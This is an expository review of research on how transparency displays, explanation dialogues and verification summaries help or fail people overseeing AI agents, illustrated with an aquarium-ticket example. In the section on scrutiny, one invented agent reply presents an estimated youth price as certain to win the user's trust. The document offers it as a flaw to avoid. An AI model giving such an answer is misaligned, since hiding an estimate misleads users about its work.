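Reliable agents make the problem harder. Gegoff and colleagues gave 193 people advice that was accurate either 65% or 90% of the time, with a medium- or high-transparency display. Participants also judged whether the information behind each recommendation was accurate, so a lucky guess about the vehicle would not count as a hit. When the advice was 65% accurate, people tended to reject correct recommendations, and high transparency removed this tendency. When it was 90% accurate, people tended to accept wrong ones, and high transparency did not help. The researchers suggest that people check less when advice has nearly always been right. If so, a fuller display protects users least when errors are rare, which is the situation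 Bainbridge warned about.

One possible remedy is to give people the information without a recommendation, so that they have to think for themselves. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) tested this by giving participants no extra information, a medium amount or a lot, and having each person do some missions with recommendations and some without. Without a recommendation, people were better at judging whether the system's information was accurate, but they chose vehicles more slowly and less accurately. Extra information significantly improved their choices only when a recommendation came with it. Hiding the savings figure might therefore make the parent look harder at the prices but still choose a worse ticket.

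The value of a higher hit rate also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The experiments counted a needless rejection and a wrong acceptance equally. At home, if the parent rejects a correct savings figure, they may lose a few minutes checking it, but if they accept a wrong one, they could buy passes that they can't return. A display that mainly reduces needless rejections would then be worth less than the gain in accuracy suggests.

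### Details on request, and advice to be careful

Many products keep the screen simple by putting the agent's reasoning behind a "show details" button. In principle, people who ask for information should read it more carefully. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* tested this idea in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students.

In the first experiment, participants looked over each mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty, and then chose the low- or high-transparency display. In the second, they started with the low-transparency display and could switch to the other at any time with one click. Participants chose the high-transparency display for only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, even though the extra information appeared without delay or penalty. Across both experiments, 33 of the 161 students never chose it.

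Participants chose the fuller display more often on missions that looked difficult. In the first experiment, the missions where they chose it had an average difficulty rating of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the rest. The stakes made no detectable difference. They chose it for 40% of missions labelled high-risk and 37% of those labelled low-risk, although mistakes on high-risk missions cost them more of their bonus. Being able to choose did not make their decisions more accurate than having either display all the time.

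This is a problem for a "show details" button because neither apparent difficulty nor surprise is a reliable sign of an error. An assumption that could change the result should be visible without a click, and the other details can go behind the button.

Telling people to be careful doesn't seem to work either. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), some participants received a message whenever their trust in the advice was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The messages did not improve accuracy, whether the display was simple or detailed. Warnings in a consumer product would usually have to be even vaguer. The experimenters knew which advice was wrong, but a product can't detect that its user trusts it too much unless it has already detected the error.

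A display that helps on average may also do nothing for some users. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) compared people with different levels of attention control, the ability to stay focused on what matters and ignore distractions. More transparency made people with higher attention control more accurate, but it did not benefit those with lower control. The experiment compared different people, so it doesn't show that someone loses the benefit when tired or interrupted, though that seems plausible. Designers should at least test a detailed display on people who find it hard to concentrate, not only on the colleagues who built it.

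### Two meta-analyses that reach different conclusions

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023), which statistically combines the results of many experiments, among other sources for the view that transparency can go with more accurate use of automation without adding time or workload. However, in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi (2023) found "little evidence" that transparency is a principle designers can apply generally.

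The two analyses selected and grouped their studies differently. According to Rajabiyazdi, Sargent and colleagues included 81 studies and did not specify the basis for comparing them. Her own search found 46 eligible experiments, all randomised, of which 30 measured task performance. She then sorted them by whether the more transparent version added one type of information, two types, or more. Her main example covers the ten experiments that added just one type. According to her *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, these ten do not show that transparency improves performance on average.

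Combining more studies gives a more precise average, but the average is hard to interpret if some experiments added a single icon and others a full account of the agent's reasoning. Restricting the analysis to similar studies makes the question clearer but leaves less data, and ten experiments might easily miss a modest benefit. Rajabiyazdi's result therefore doesn't prove a benefit for this kind of comparison, but it doesn't rule one out.

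Rajabiyazdi also used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect of transparency differs from one experiment to another. For each experiment i, let dᵢ be the difference between the two displays in standard deviations, and vᵢ the uncertainty (variance) of that estimate. Let τ² be the variance of the true effects across experiments. The average effect is then

μ = Σwᵢdᵢ / Σwᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / (vᵢ + τ²).

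A designer with a new product needs more than this average. The prediction interval gives the range in which the true effect in a new, comparable setting will probably fall:

μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of the average and t is about 2.3 for ten experiments. As an invented example, suppose that the average effect is 0.3, with a standard error of 0.14, and that τ is 0.4. The average is then probably above zero, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.57. But the prediction interval runs from about −0.7 to 1.3, so transparency could still do considerable harm in a particular product. Rajabiyazdi's ten experiments did not even establish that the average was above zero.

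Kunar, Montana and Watson found that making computer-aided detection more transparent led to worse decisions in a visual search task, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions*. Rajabiyazdi's own experiment found no benefit. In it, 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic parts with the help of a machine-learning aid, whose reasons were shown as a graph, as rules or as both. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

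Her meta-analysis has gaps too. When she presented it, she had not yet checked the quality of the studies or the risk that journals had published mostly positive results. Some experiments reported too little data for her to use. She also had not yet analysed trust, workload or situation awareness.

The combined analysis of the six vehicle experiments is more informative for oversight than either of these, because it separates hits from correct rejections. Average task performance could improve through hits alone. However, all six experiments come from one research group and use one task.

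### From trained students to people at home

Twelve of the 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed used participants who were not experts in the work, mostly students or local residents. The reviewers consider this a weakness, since real drone operators may behave differently. For consumer products, using non-experts is partly a strength, although the participants had several advantages over someone using an agent at home.

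Before the 2024 experiment, the students watched a 20-minute presentation, did 20 practice missions, and then watched another presentation about the display. Even this training may not have been enough. In the second experiment of *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, people who used the high-transparency display for their first 50 missions did no better than people who started with the low-transparency one. A benefit appeared only in the last block, after everyone had completed 100 missions. That comparison involved just 58 people, but it suggests that users have to learn how to read a detailed display, and few people using an agent to compare aquarium tickets will get that much practice.

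The students also found out after each mission whether the advice had been right, so they could learn when to trust it. A parent who buys the wrong passes may never find out. The vehicle screen showed every fact needed to catch a mistake, but the aquarium agent's mistakes involve facts on pages the parent hasn't opened, or facts about the family that the agent never asked for.

The students also made one choice at a time, with the advice in front of them and up to 25 seconds to decide, whereas an agent may work for several minutes while its user does something else. That resembles the monitoring studies in van de Merwe and colleagues' review more than the studies of proposals, and the monitoring studies gave the least clear results. A display that updates continuously is of little use to someone who isn't looking at it, so for these users the designer may do better to limit the live display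 to a line or two about the current step and save reasons and projected outcomes until the agent needs a decision.

Finally, the Recommender was wrong in a quarter of the missions, so the students had good reason to stay alert. A successful consumer agent would be wrong far less often. Its users would see long runs of correct work with sensible explanations, and the results from Gegoff and colleagues suggest that a fuller display would then do little to help them notice a rare error.

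## Answering the user's follow-up questions

Designers of a display have to anticipate what users will want to know, whereas in a dialogue users can ask. Letting users ask goes back to expert systems, programs that gave advice by applying rules collected from specialists. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, describes how their builders started with something close to an execution trace. MYCIN, a medical system from the 1970s, let users ask "how?" and "why?". Asking "how?" brought up a proof trace, a record of the rules that had led to the conclusion. Users could ask "why?" when MYCIN requested a piece of information, and it replied with the goals it was still working on.

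These answers were easy to generate because the program already kept the records, but users found them hard to follow. They were organised like the rule base, were repetitive, included internal steps such as arithmetic, and gave minute detail when the user wanted an overview. Later systems edited the trace. BLAH (1980), for example, cut whatever the user was presumed to know and split long explanations into parts.

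Even an edited proof trace shows only how the rules applied to one case, so readers have to work out the general rules for themselves. Gilbert argues that they can do this only if they already know a lot about the rules, so a trace may help an engineer debug the system but is of little use to a typical user. A trace also records only the rules that succeeded, which makes "why not?" questions hard to answer.

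Gilbert proposes that the user and the system work out the explanation together. In one strategy, the system assumes the user knows enough to understand a short answer, and fills in gaps when the user asks. The system then doesn't need detailed information about what the user knows, which Gilbert thought it could rarely get from a typical session. But the strategy fails when users don't notice a gap, as can happen with the estimated youth price.

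People also seemed reluctant to ask computers for explanations. Gilbert reports that explanations are common throughout advice conversations between people, but that users of computer systems rarely asked for them, even in experiments where a hidden person played the computer. They may not have expected a helpful answer. That has probably changed now that so many people use chatbots, but users who ask more questions may still not ask the right ones.

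### The moves in an explanation dialogue

In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) analysed 398 explanation dialogues so they could base a dialogue system on how people really explain things. The dialogues came from journalists' interviews, Supreme Court transcripts, Reddit question-and-answer sessions and conversations with chatbots. The researchers labelled each part by hand, then worked out which moves people made and in what order. The aquarium examples in this table are invented.

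| Move | Example | What can come next |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Why did you use $20 for the five-year-old?" | An explanation, or a clarifying question from the agent |
| Explanation | "I found no youth price, so I estimated one." | An acknowledgement, a follow-up, a challenge or the end |
| Acknowledgement | "I see." | An acknowledgement in return, a follow-up or the end |
| Follow-up | "Which pages did you look at?" | A further explanation |
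| Challenge | "That's too high. My sister paid less." | Agreement, a counterargument or a further explanation |

The agent can also begin the dialogue with an explanation the user didn't request. If the user challenges an explanation, the two can argue the point within that dialogue and return to the original topic once they have settled it. A question about something else starts a new dialogue.

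Challenges were common in most conversations between people but almost absent from those with chatbots. The chatbot data came from only five transcripts, so this is weak evidence about how people treat machines in general. Still, the finding should concern designers, because a challenge is how a user tells the agent that it has made a mistake.

Madumal and colleagues tested the protocol with 14 people playing *Ticket to Ride*, a game in which players compete to build train routes. A software agent predicted the opponent's plans, partly by tracking where the opponent was looking, and advised the player through a chat window. A researcher secretly wrote the agent's messages from its predictions, following the protocol. In one exchange, the agent predicted a route from Pittsburgh to Houston, and the player objected that the opponent was going to El Paso. The agent agreed, because the opponent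 was now looking at El Paso.

Of the 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the protocol. The other five broke its turn-taking rules, for instance when a player asked a follow-up question and then started an argument without waiting for the answer. A consumer product has to handle such violations, since users won't learn a protocol before complaining about something like a ticket price.

The test showed that the protocol describes the structure of these conversations well, but it didn't measure whether players understood the explanations or caught wrong predictions. An earlier model by the philosopher Douglas Walton includes a separate stage for examining whether an explanation has succeeded, but Madumal and colleagues found no such stage in their data. People only acknowledged the explanation, which is poor evidence that they understood it, and many dialogues ended without even an acknowledgment.

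Even the opening question can be ambiguous. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of request for explanation, for use in discussions among medical experts. The speaker may accept a claim but not know why it is true, disagree with it and want a justification, or not understand one of its terms. A parent who asks "why $20?" could mean any of these. "I found no youth price" answers a parent who wants to know what happened, but gives a parent who doubts the figure no reason to believe it.

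### Finding where two versions of events differ

Dennis and Oren designed a stricter dialogue for agents that store their beliefs and plans in readable form. The user and the agent each have a version of events, consisting of the available plans, what was true at each moment, what the agent perceived and what it did. They reveal these versions a piece at a time:

1. The user asks why the agent did something, or why it didn't. In the second case, the agent can ask why the user expected it to.
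2. Whoever has to justify the action names the plan behind it.
3. The other side can accept the plan, say that it doesn't know of any such plan, propose a different one or ask why this one applied.
4. The first side lists the beliefs that triggered the plan, and the other side accepts or disputes each of them.
5. If they dispute a belief, they trace it to its source, which is either something the agent perceived or an earlier plan. An earlier plan takes them back to step 3.

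The dialogue can't go on forever, because each time it returns to step 3 it has moved to an earlier moment. Dennis and Oren also prove that whenever the two versions contain different actions, some dialogue traces the difference to a plan, a priority between plans, or a perception.

Suppose a ticket agent worked this way and had a written plan to choose resident tickets if the site offers them and the family lives in Washington State. The parent sees ordinary tickets in the cart and asks why the agent didn't choose resident ones. The agent asks why the parent expected them, and the two compare versions.

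| Point of comparison | Parent's version | Agent's version |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | Choose resident tickets if both conditions are met | The same |
| The site offers resident tickets | Yes | Yes |
| The family lives in Washington | Yes, from the start | No such belief at any point |

When the parent asks about the last row, the agent replies that it did not have this information when it began. The parent now knows that the plan was fine and that the missing information caused the problem, and can fix it by telling the agent that the family lives in Seattle.

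The method doesn't assume that the agent is at fault. In Dennis and Oren's example, a rover stops at a waypoint although its supervisor expected it to drive on and take a sample. The rover and supervisor agree about the rover's position and goal, but the supervisor thinks the terrain is safe and the rover has just perceived that it isn't, so the supervisor probably needs correcting.

No one has yet shown that ordinary users can hold such a dialogue. In the demonstration, software played both the human and the robot, and Dennis and Oren chose the published examples from a much larger set because they made intuitive sense. Many of the others included points that both sides already agreed on, so Dennis and Oren add a strategy in which each side asks only about things it disagrees with. They also assume that neither side forgets a belief or misapplies a rule, which may be unrealistic for a parent.

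The comparison is also limited as a tool for oversight because it finds only disagreements. If the parent also thinks that a youth ticket costs $20, the two versions match and the dialogue reveals no error, even if both are wrong. The user must also notice an unexpected action before starting the dialogue, so the method can help people understand an error but does little to help them notice one.

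### Chatting with remote vehicles

Supervisors of underwater vehicles have a stronger reason to ask questions, because they can't see the vehicle. In *MIRIAM*, Hastie, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2017) present a chat window beside a map of the mission. An operator can ask about a vehicle's plan, progress, faults or arrival time. MIRIAM takes the answers from a database of mission plans, vehicle status and reports. It can also use the previous question to interpret a new one, so an operator who has asked where a survey is can then ask, "What time did it finish?"

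Either MIRIAM or the operator can start an exchange. MIRIAM sends unprompted warnings about events such as a fault, a low battery or a change of objective, and pins critical alerts so they stay visible. The operator can also use the chat to set reminders.

In *Keep Me in the Loop*, Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018) found evidence that the MIRIAM interface helps operators maintain situation awareness, whatever their cognitive style. In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) reported that awareness was higher with the chat and the map together than with the map alone. MIRIAM also sends warnings, so some of this benefit may come from the warnings rather than from being able to ask questions.

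*Explainable Autonomy* adds answers to "why?" and "why not?". An expert watched recordings of missions and explained the vehicle's behaviour aloud. The researchers turned these comments into a decision tree, which MIRIAM compares with the current state of the mission to find possible reasons. For example, if an operator asks why a vehicle is spiralling upwards, MIRIAM might answer that it is either getting a GPS fix or moving to a safe depth, with medium confidence in each. If the operator asks again later, MIRIAM may be able to confirm the GPS fix with high confidence.

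This approach works with any vehicle software, including software that is hard to interpret. But the reasons come from an expert's reading of the vehicle's behaviour rather than from the program that controls it, so they could be convincing without matching how the program made its decisions.

The researchers compared three styles of answer with 21 people who worked with underwater vehicles, seven for each style. People gave brief answers listing several possible reasons the highest rating for improving their understanding of what the vehicles were doing, 6.1 out of 7, compared with 5.6 for several detailed reasons and 5.2 for a single detailed reason. A single reason can mislead when the evidence is still unclear. In one of the three test scenarios, the most likely reason changed between the operator's first question and the second.

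These are experts' ratings of their own understanding, and the groups were very small. The experiment didn't test whether any of the styles helped people spot a fault. It is also unclear whether someone at home would prefer a list of possibilities to one firm answer.

Conversation can also introduce errors. In *Automation Bias with a Conversational Interface*, participants reported information to an agent in everyday language, and the agent restated each report in a structured form for them to accept or reject. The agent was right 92% of the time, but participants sometimes confirmed its misreadings even though they knew what they had meant. The researchers suspect automation bias and complacency, and conclude that some users failed to maintain situation awareness. A parent who asks the aquarium agent to confirm that it has understood the request could also accept a misreading.

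### Questioning a language model about a decision

MIRIAM's answers come from templates, partly because its customers wanted predictable wording. A language model can answer almost any question in fluent prose. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether such answers help people decide when to follow an AI system's advice ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). The study had 306 participants, more than three quarters of whom had no background in machine learning. They judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. For each applicant, they gave a first answer, saw the AI's prediction, which was right 70% of the time, and then gave a final answer.

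One group saw the predictions without explanations. The other four could explore the same set of explanations, such as which facts had influenced a prediction most or what change to the application would reverse it, but each group did so in a different way:

- A dashboard had a tab for each type of explanation.
- A simple chatbot offered questions to choose from with buttons and menus.
- An "evaluative" chatbot worked in the same way, but also brought up the three facts that the participant had given as reasons for their first answer.
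- A chatbot based on GPT-4 answered questions that participants typed in their own words.

Users could change an application in the dashboard and see the new prediction, so the comparison is between a conversation and another interactive way of exploring explanations.

The middle columns of this table show what participants did when their first answer differed from the AI's prediction and one of the two had to be right. These measures resemble the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate, but leave out cases in which the participant agreed with the AI from the start.

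| Version | Average time spent | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | Kept their own answer when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 22 minutes | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 34 minutes | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Simple chatbot | 52 minutes | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Evaluative chatbot | 45 minutes | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 62 minutes | 48% | 11% | 63% |

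Every form of explanation made people significantly more likely to abandon a correct answer for a wrong AI prediction, and the GPT-4 chatbot was significantly worse than the dashboard in this respect. Only the simple chatbot significantly increased the share of correct predictions that people switched to. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, and every group scored below the 70% they would have achieved by always copying the AI.

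He and colleagues say in their abstract that conversation improved users' understanding, but their main test of that claim found no significant difference between the dashboard and the first two chatbots. They also compared the three facts that participants said had mattered most to their decisions with the three that had most influenced the AI's predictions. Participants who used the GPT-4 chatbot matched the AI's ranking least well. This is an imperfect test of understanding, because someone could understand the AI's reasons and still disagree with them. But these participants followed the AI's predictions 89% of the time, so disagreement is unlikely to fully explain the mismatch.

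The abstract also reports higher trust with the conversational interface, although the paper elsewhere calls the improvement over the dashboard limited. Most trust measures correlated strongly with how much people relied on the AI. Because participants already accepted too many wrong predictions, greater trust may not be a benefit.

One reason to be cautious about the GPT-4 result is that the researchers added that version as a follow-up to their preregistered comparison. GPT-4 is also an old model now, and participants may have spent some of the 62 minutes waiting, because each loan required an average of 13 calls to the model. With ten applicants and a 70% accurate AI, each person saw only about three wrong predictions. The task also involved single predictions, so participants had no sequence of actions to question. These limitations don't explain why all four forms of explanation made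 people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

### Why a good conversation can mislead

He et al. suggest that exploring the explanations gave participants an illusion of explanatory depth, meaning that they thought they understood the AI much better than they did, and that they overestimated what it could do. GPT-4 may have strengthened the effect by turning charts and numbers into coherent prose that sounded more plausible. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of fluency, though, because the GPT-4 version also let people type any question they liked.

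The content of the answers may matter as much as their style. All the explanations described how the AI had reached its prediction. If the AI wrongly rejected an applicant, a user who asked which facts mattered most would learn why it had rejected them, and each further question could add to a one-sided case. The answers in this experiment contained no independent evidence about whether the applicant was creditworthy, although asking questions can feel like checking. Even the evaluative chatbot, which was meant to make people reconsider their own reasons and the AI's, did not help them reject more wrong predictions.

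Wolff, de Boer and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Explanations to Resolve Misalignments in Behaviour Support Agents*, aim instead to let users scrutinise an agent through dialogue, and say explicitly that they are not trying to convince users or gain their trust. In their example, an agent that encourages exercise recommends a run, and the user objects because it is raining. The correction needed depends on what the agent has missed. It may not know about the rain, it may know but not realise that the user prefers to avoid running in it, or it may need to learn that the user never wants to run in the rain at all.

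The dialogue begins with a short explanation that gives the agent's goal, the recommended action and the circumstances it considered. The user points to the part that seems wrong. What happens next depends on the agent's reason for believing it:

- If it follows from facts that the agent treats as certain, the agent shows the smallest set of facts that leads to it, and the user removes whatever is false.
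- If it is only an assumption, the agent asks what the user would put in its place. It can then show which preference led it to reject that alternative, or which condition was not met, and let the user change it.
- If the alternative is new to the agent, it asks when the alternative should apply and how it ranks against the others.

In the design by Wolff and colleagues, the dialogue ends when the agent has updated its knowledge, whereas in the protocol by Madumal and colleagues it can end as soon as the agent has given an explanation. Wolff and colleagues have not tested their design with users, and they acknowledge that people could delete something the agent needs to operate safely. The design also requires an agent with explicit facts and rules, which a web assistant built on a language model doesn't have.

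The same purpose could still guide how a web assistant answers. Suppose adult day tickets cost $35, the two-year-old gets in free and the family's passes cost $340 (invented prices). If a youth ticket costs $20, four visits cost 4 × ($35 + $35 + $20) = $360, so the passes save $20. If a youth ticket costs less than $15, day tickets are cheaper. The parent asks, "Are you sure about the youth price?"

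An answer designed to win trust might be, "Yes, $20 is typical for a large aquarium, and passes are a great choice for families." One designed for scrutiny would be, "No, I estimated it. The passes only save you money if a youth ticket costs more than $15, so check that before you buy." The second answer is just as fluent, but it gives the parent one fact to check and explains how it would affect the decision.

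### Who can raise a subject, and what counts as an answer

The user should be able to ask about anything at any time, but the agent has to raise some subjects itself. MIRIAM tells operators that the battery is running out without being asked. A ticket agent should likewise volunteer its assumptions about prices or residency. Gilbert points out that people in conversation can interrupt at roughly the end of every clause, whereas the computer systems of the time made users wait. This is a reason for a chat assistant to give short answers and let the user interrupt long ones.

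An agent also needs more than one way to say that it doesn't know, because the user's next step depends on the reason. In the *Ticket to Ride* experiment, the researcher playing the agent had a standard reply, "I'm unable to answer that", which gave players no idea what to do next. If a ticket agent hadn't looked for the youth price, the parent could tell it to look. If it had looked and found nothing, the parent could phone the aquarium. If it had found two different prices, the parent could choose between the sources, and if it had kept no record of why it chose one, the parent could check the price instead of asking why.

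A language model can't reliably make these distinctions unaided, so the software should take the answer from the execution trace where it can, and prevent the model from replacing "I found no youth price" with a guess. When the trace supports several explanations, the software should give a short list of possibilities, as MIRIAM does, rather than a single confident explanation.

Finally, the agent should point to evidence when a fact could change the user's decision and checking it takes less effort than redoing the task. The evidence has to match the question. The relevant entry in the trace may be enough if the parent asks what the agent did, but a parent who asks whether $20 is correct needs the aquarium's price list. A longer account of how the agent arrived at $20 would repeat the problem in the loan experiment. A bare link might reassure people who never open it, so the agent should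 quote the line that gives the price, or say that none of the pages it opened gives a price.

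## Helping users check finished work

A line quoted from the price list helps a user check the agent's comparison because reading it takes seconds, while repeating the comparison might take fifteen minutes. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it helps them verify the AI's answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) treats overreliance as partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. If checking an answer is nearly as much work as producing it, they may accept it unchecked.

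A user with a finished answer can accept it unchecked, check it, or do the task without the agent. As in the rule for interrupting, p is the chance of a mistake, L the resulting loss and r the chance that the user catches the mistake. V is the effort of checking and T the effort of doing the task without the agent.

| What the user does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Accepts the answer unread | pL |
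| Checks it | V + p(1 − r)L |
| Redoes the task | T |

(This assumes that users who redo the task get it right, and that fixing an error costs nothing extra.)

Suppose one answer in five is wrong, a wrong answer costs $50, and the user's time is worth 50 cents a minute. Accepting the answer costs $10 on average, and redoing the task in 15 minutes costs $7.50. A four-minute check that catches 80% of errors is better than either, because it costs $2 in time and an average of $2 in missed errors. But if that check takes 12 minutes, the total rises to $8, and if it takes four minutes but catches only 30% of errors, the total is $9. In both cases the user would do better to redo the task. An explanation can therefore help by making the check quicker or more thorough, but a quicker check that misses more errors may be worth less than a slower one.

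### Checking with the full record

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how well people check an agent's work, using Magentic-UI. In the first, the researchers had participants run the aquarium task described earlier alongside two other tasks, to see how people check work when their attention is divided.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant cart | 9 | 1 |
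| Save every tuna appetiser on a recipe site to a file | 10 | 5 |
| Work out the saving from aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

The order roughly matches how hard the results are to check, though the later tasks may also have been harder for the agent. A user can check a cart by looking in it, but has to know what else is on the site to notice a missing recipe. In most of the failed recipe attempts, the agent never scrolled down to the appetiser section, but a user who glanced at the screenshot would still have seen the right heading.

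Several participants looked mainly at the final result, or opened the trace only if something in it seemed unlikely. This approach saves effort, but it can't catch a wrong number that looks plausible. One participant found it hard to go back and review the work after missing something when it happened.

### Three shorter versions of the record

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries of a finished run. All three linked to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted, and participants could still open the full trace.

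- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes in order.
- The cited text described the answer and how the agent reached it, with links from names and actions to the evidence.
- The specification listed requirements and assumptions. Requirements are conditions that a correct answer must meet, such as covering two adults. Assumptions are choices the agent made that affect the answer, such as supposing that the family will bring no guests.

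Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct. They saw three answers with each summary, two wrong and one right. The researchers prepared the summaries by hand.

| | Flowchart | Cited text | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged rightly | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right answers judged rightly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per answer | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
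| Participants' estimate of the time to do the task themselves | 7.5 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 7.1 minutes |

The specification looks best for catching errors, but the comparison is weak. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Each summary also had its own tasks, so the specification's may have been easier. The researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct verdict for both wrong answers shown with cited text, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other summaries.

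The measured times are discouraging for the argument that summaries reduce the effort of checking. With the specification, participants took longer to check the work than they expected the whole task to take. This gap may be misleading, because the measured times include thinking aloud and typing reasons, and the scale for estimates stopped at "10+". Even so, none of the summaries made checking clearly quick. Participants also went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the cited text. Some found it hard to understand a list of conditions without seeing the order of events.

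People's opinions of the designs didn't match their performance very well. Eight participants ranked the designs by how well they would support checking, and on average they put the original Magentic-UI interface first because of its detail. But it came last in the overall preference ranking, which all twelve participants completed.

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they most often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct." Others trusted an answer because it came with evidence. Some overlooked important information, for instance by not opening all the screenshots.

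### How a reasonable process hides a wrong assumption

The aquarium task shows why this reasoning fails. Suppose the agent reports the following steps:

1. It opened the aquarium's website and chose the Family pass, at $249 a year.
2. It found an adult day ticket at $35 and used $20 for the five-year-old. The two-year-old gets in free.
3. It calculated the cost of four visits: 4 × ($35 + $35 + $20) = $360.
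4. It subtracted the price of the pass, for a saving of $111.

The pass price comes from Seattle Aquarium's *Membership* page, and the ticket prices are the invented ones used earlier. The steps are in a sensible order and the arithmetic is right, so no box in a flowchart of them would look wrong. Even if $20 is the correct youth price, the result depends on several choices the steps leave out.

| What the agent assumed | An alternative | Saving |
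|---|---|---|
| The family pays non-resident prices | Resident prices, say $30 and $18 | $63 |
| The family buys tickets on the day | Tickets bought two weeks ahead, at 20% less | $39 |
| The family needs the Family pass | A two-adult pass at $149, with the five-year-old as a half-price guest | $171 |

Visitors to the Seattle Aquarium can save up to 20% by buying tickets at least two weeks in advance. If the family also qualified for resident prices and could combine the two discounts, four visits would cost $249.60 and the Family pass would save 60 cents. Prices also vary by date. Of the three participants in the first study who noticed this, one wanted the calculation to use the average price, one the highest price and one only weekend prices.

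A specification would help the parent by showing these choices. It could mark "price for the five-year-old" as a requirement that the agent had not confirmed, and list "non-resident prices" as an assumption. The parent can check from memory whether non-resident prices apply, just as they could if asked a clarifying question, so listing this assumption saves the most checking effort. Choosing between passes takes more work, so the list should also give the price of the alternative.

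Even an agent that lists its assumptions carefully would miss some. For example, according to Seattle Aquarium's *Hours, Discounts, Groups* page, people with a Seattle or King County library card can reserve free admission vouchers through their library. An agent that never opened that page would have no reason to list "the family won't use library vouchers" as an assumption.

### Faster checks, but no more errors caught

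In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if it was unknown whether the agent had, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the matching text and screenshot. These links were meant to reduce the time people spent searching the trace and to restore the context they had missed in the second study.

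Twelve new participants judged four answers with this design and four with a version of the original interface. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order and the pairing of tasks with designs, so the comparison is fairer than in the second study. Participants could browse the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer. The counts in this table are calculated from the averages the researchers report.

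| | Original interface | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer, from 1 to 7 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because participants accepted two more right answers. The new design didn't help them reject more wrong ones. In the vehicle experiments, fuller displays similarly raised the hit rate but not the correct-rejection rate.

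The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original interface, people who accepted an answer were noticeably less confident when it was wrong, and that doubt might have led them to look again before buying something. With the new design, they were about equally confident whether the answer was right or wrong.

The researchers report these differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages relative to how much individual results vary. For two separate groups of results,

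g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s,

where M₁ and M₂ are the averages with the new and original designs, and s is the pooled standard deviation. J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate effects. For confidence in wrong answers that people accepted, the calculation is (4.82 − 3.64) / 1.34 ≈ 0.88, which the correction reduces to 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

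| Outcome | g | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reject a wrong answer | −0.65 | A medium reduction |
| Accuracy over all answers | 0.18 | Little or no improvement |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 0.85 | A large increase |

None of these estimates is precise. The 95% confidence interval for time runs from a large reduction to a slight increase, and the one for confidence starts barely above zero. Both results rest on small subsets of the judgements, 26 for time and 22 for confidence. The same twelve people made all of them, so the intervals are probably too narrow. The time result also covers only the errors people caught. Averaged over all answers, the new design saved about 12 seconds.

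### What the ticks left out

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks made people too confident. They had based the annotations on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. Participants might have taken the ticks for an independent check. One participant complained that the system seemed "100% confident" because it showed ticks without any level of certainty.

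The kinds of error in the test may also explain why the list didn't help more. In two of the four wrong answers, the agent had left something out. In one, it named only one of the three Apple directors who had not held top executive posts when they joined the board. A link to the evidence for that director doesn't help users find the other two. In the other, it found no film that met several conditions, although one existed. One participant pointed out that users could check individual facts but not whether the agent had searched everywhere it should.

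A consumer product could avoid some of these problems by putting unconfirmed requirements at the top and showing ticks only beside facts that software has checked against a source. The aquarium agent could display "I checked the price for one date only" instead of a tick beside "four visits at the correct price". After a search, the agent could list the pages it opened and the places it didn't look. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not test these changes.

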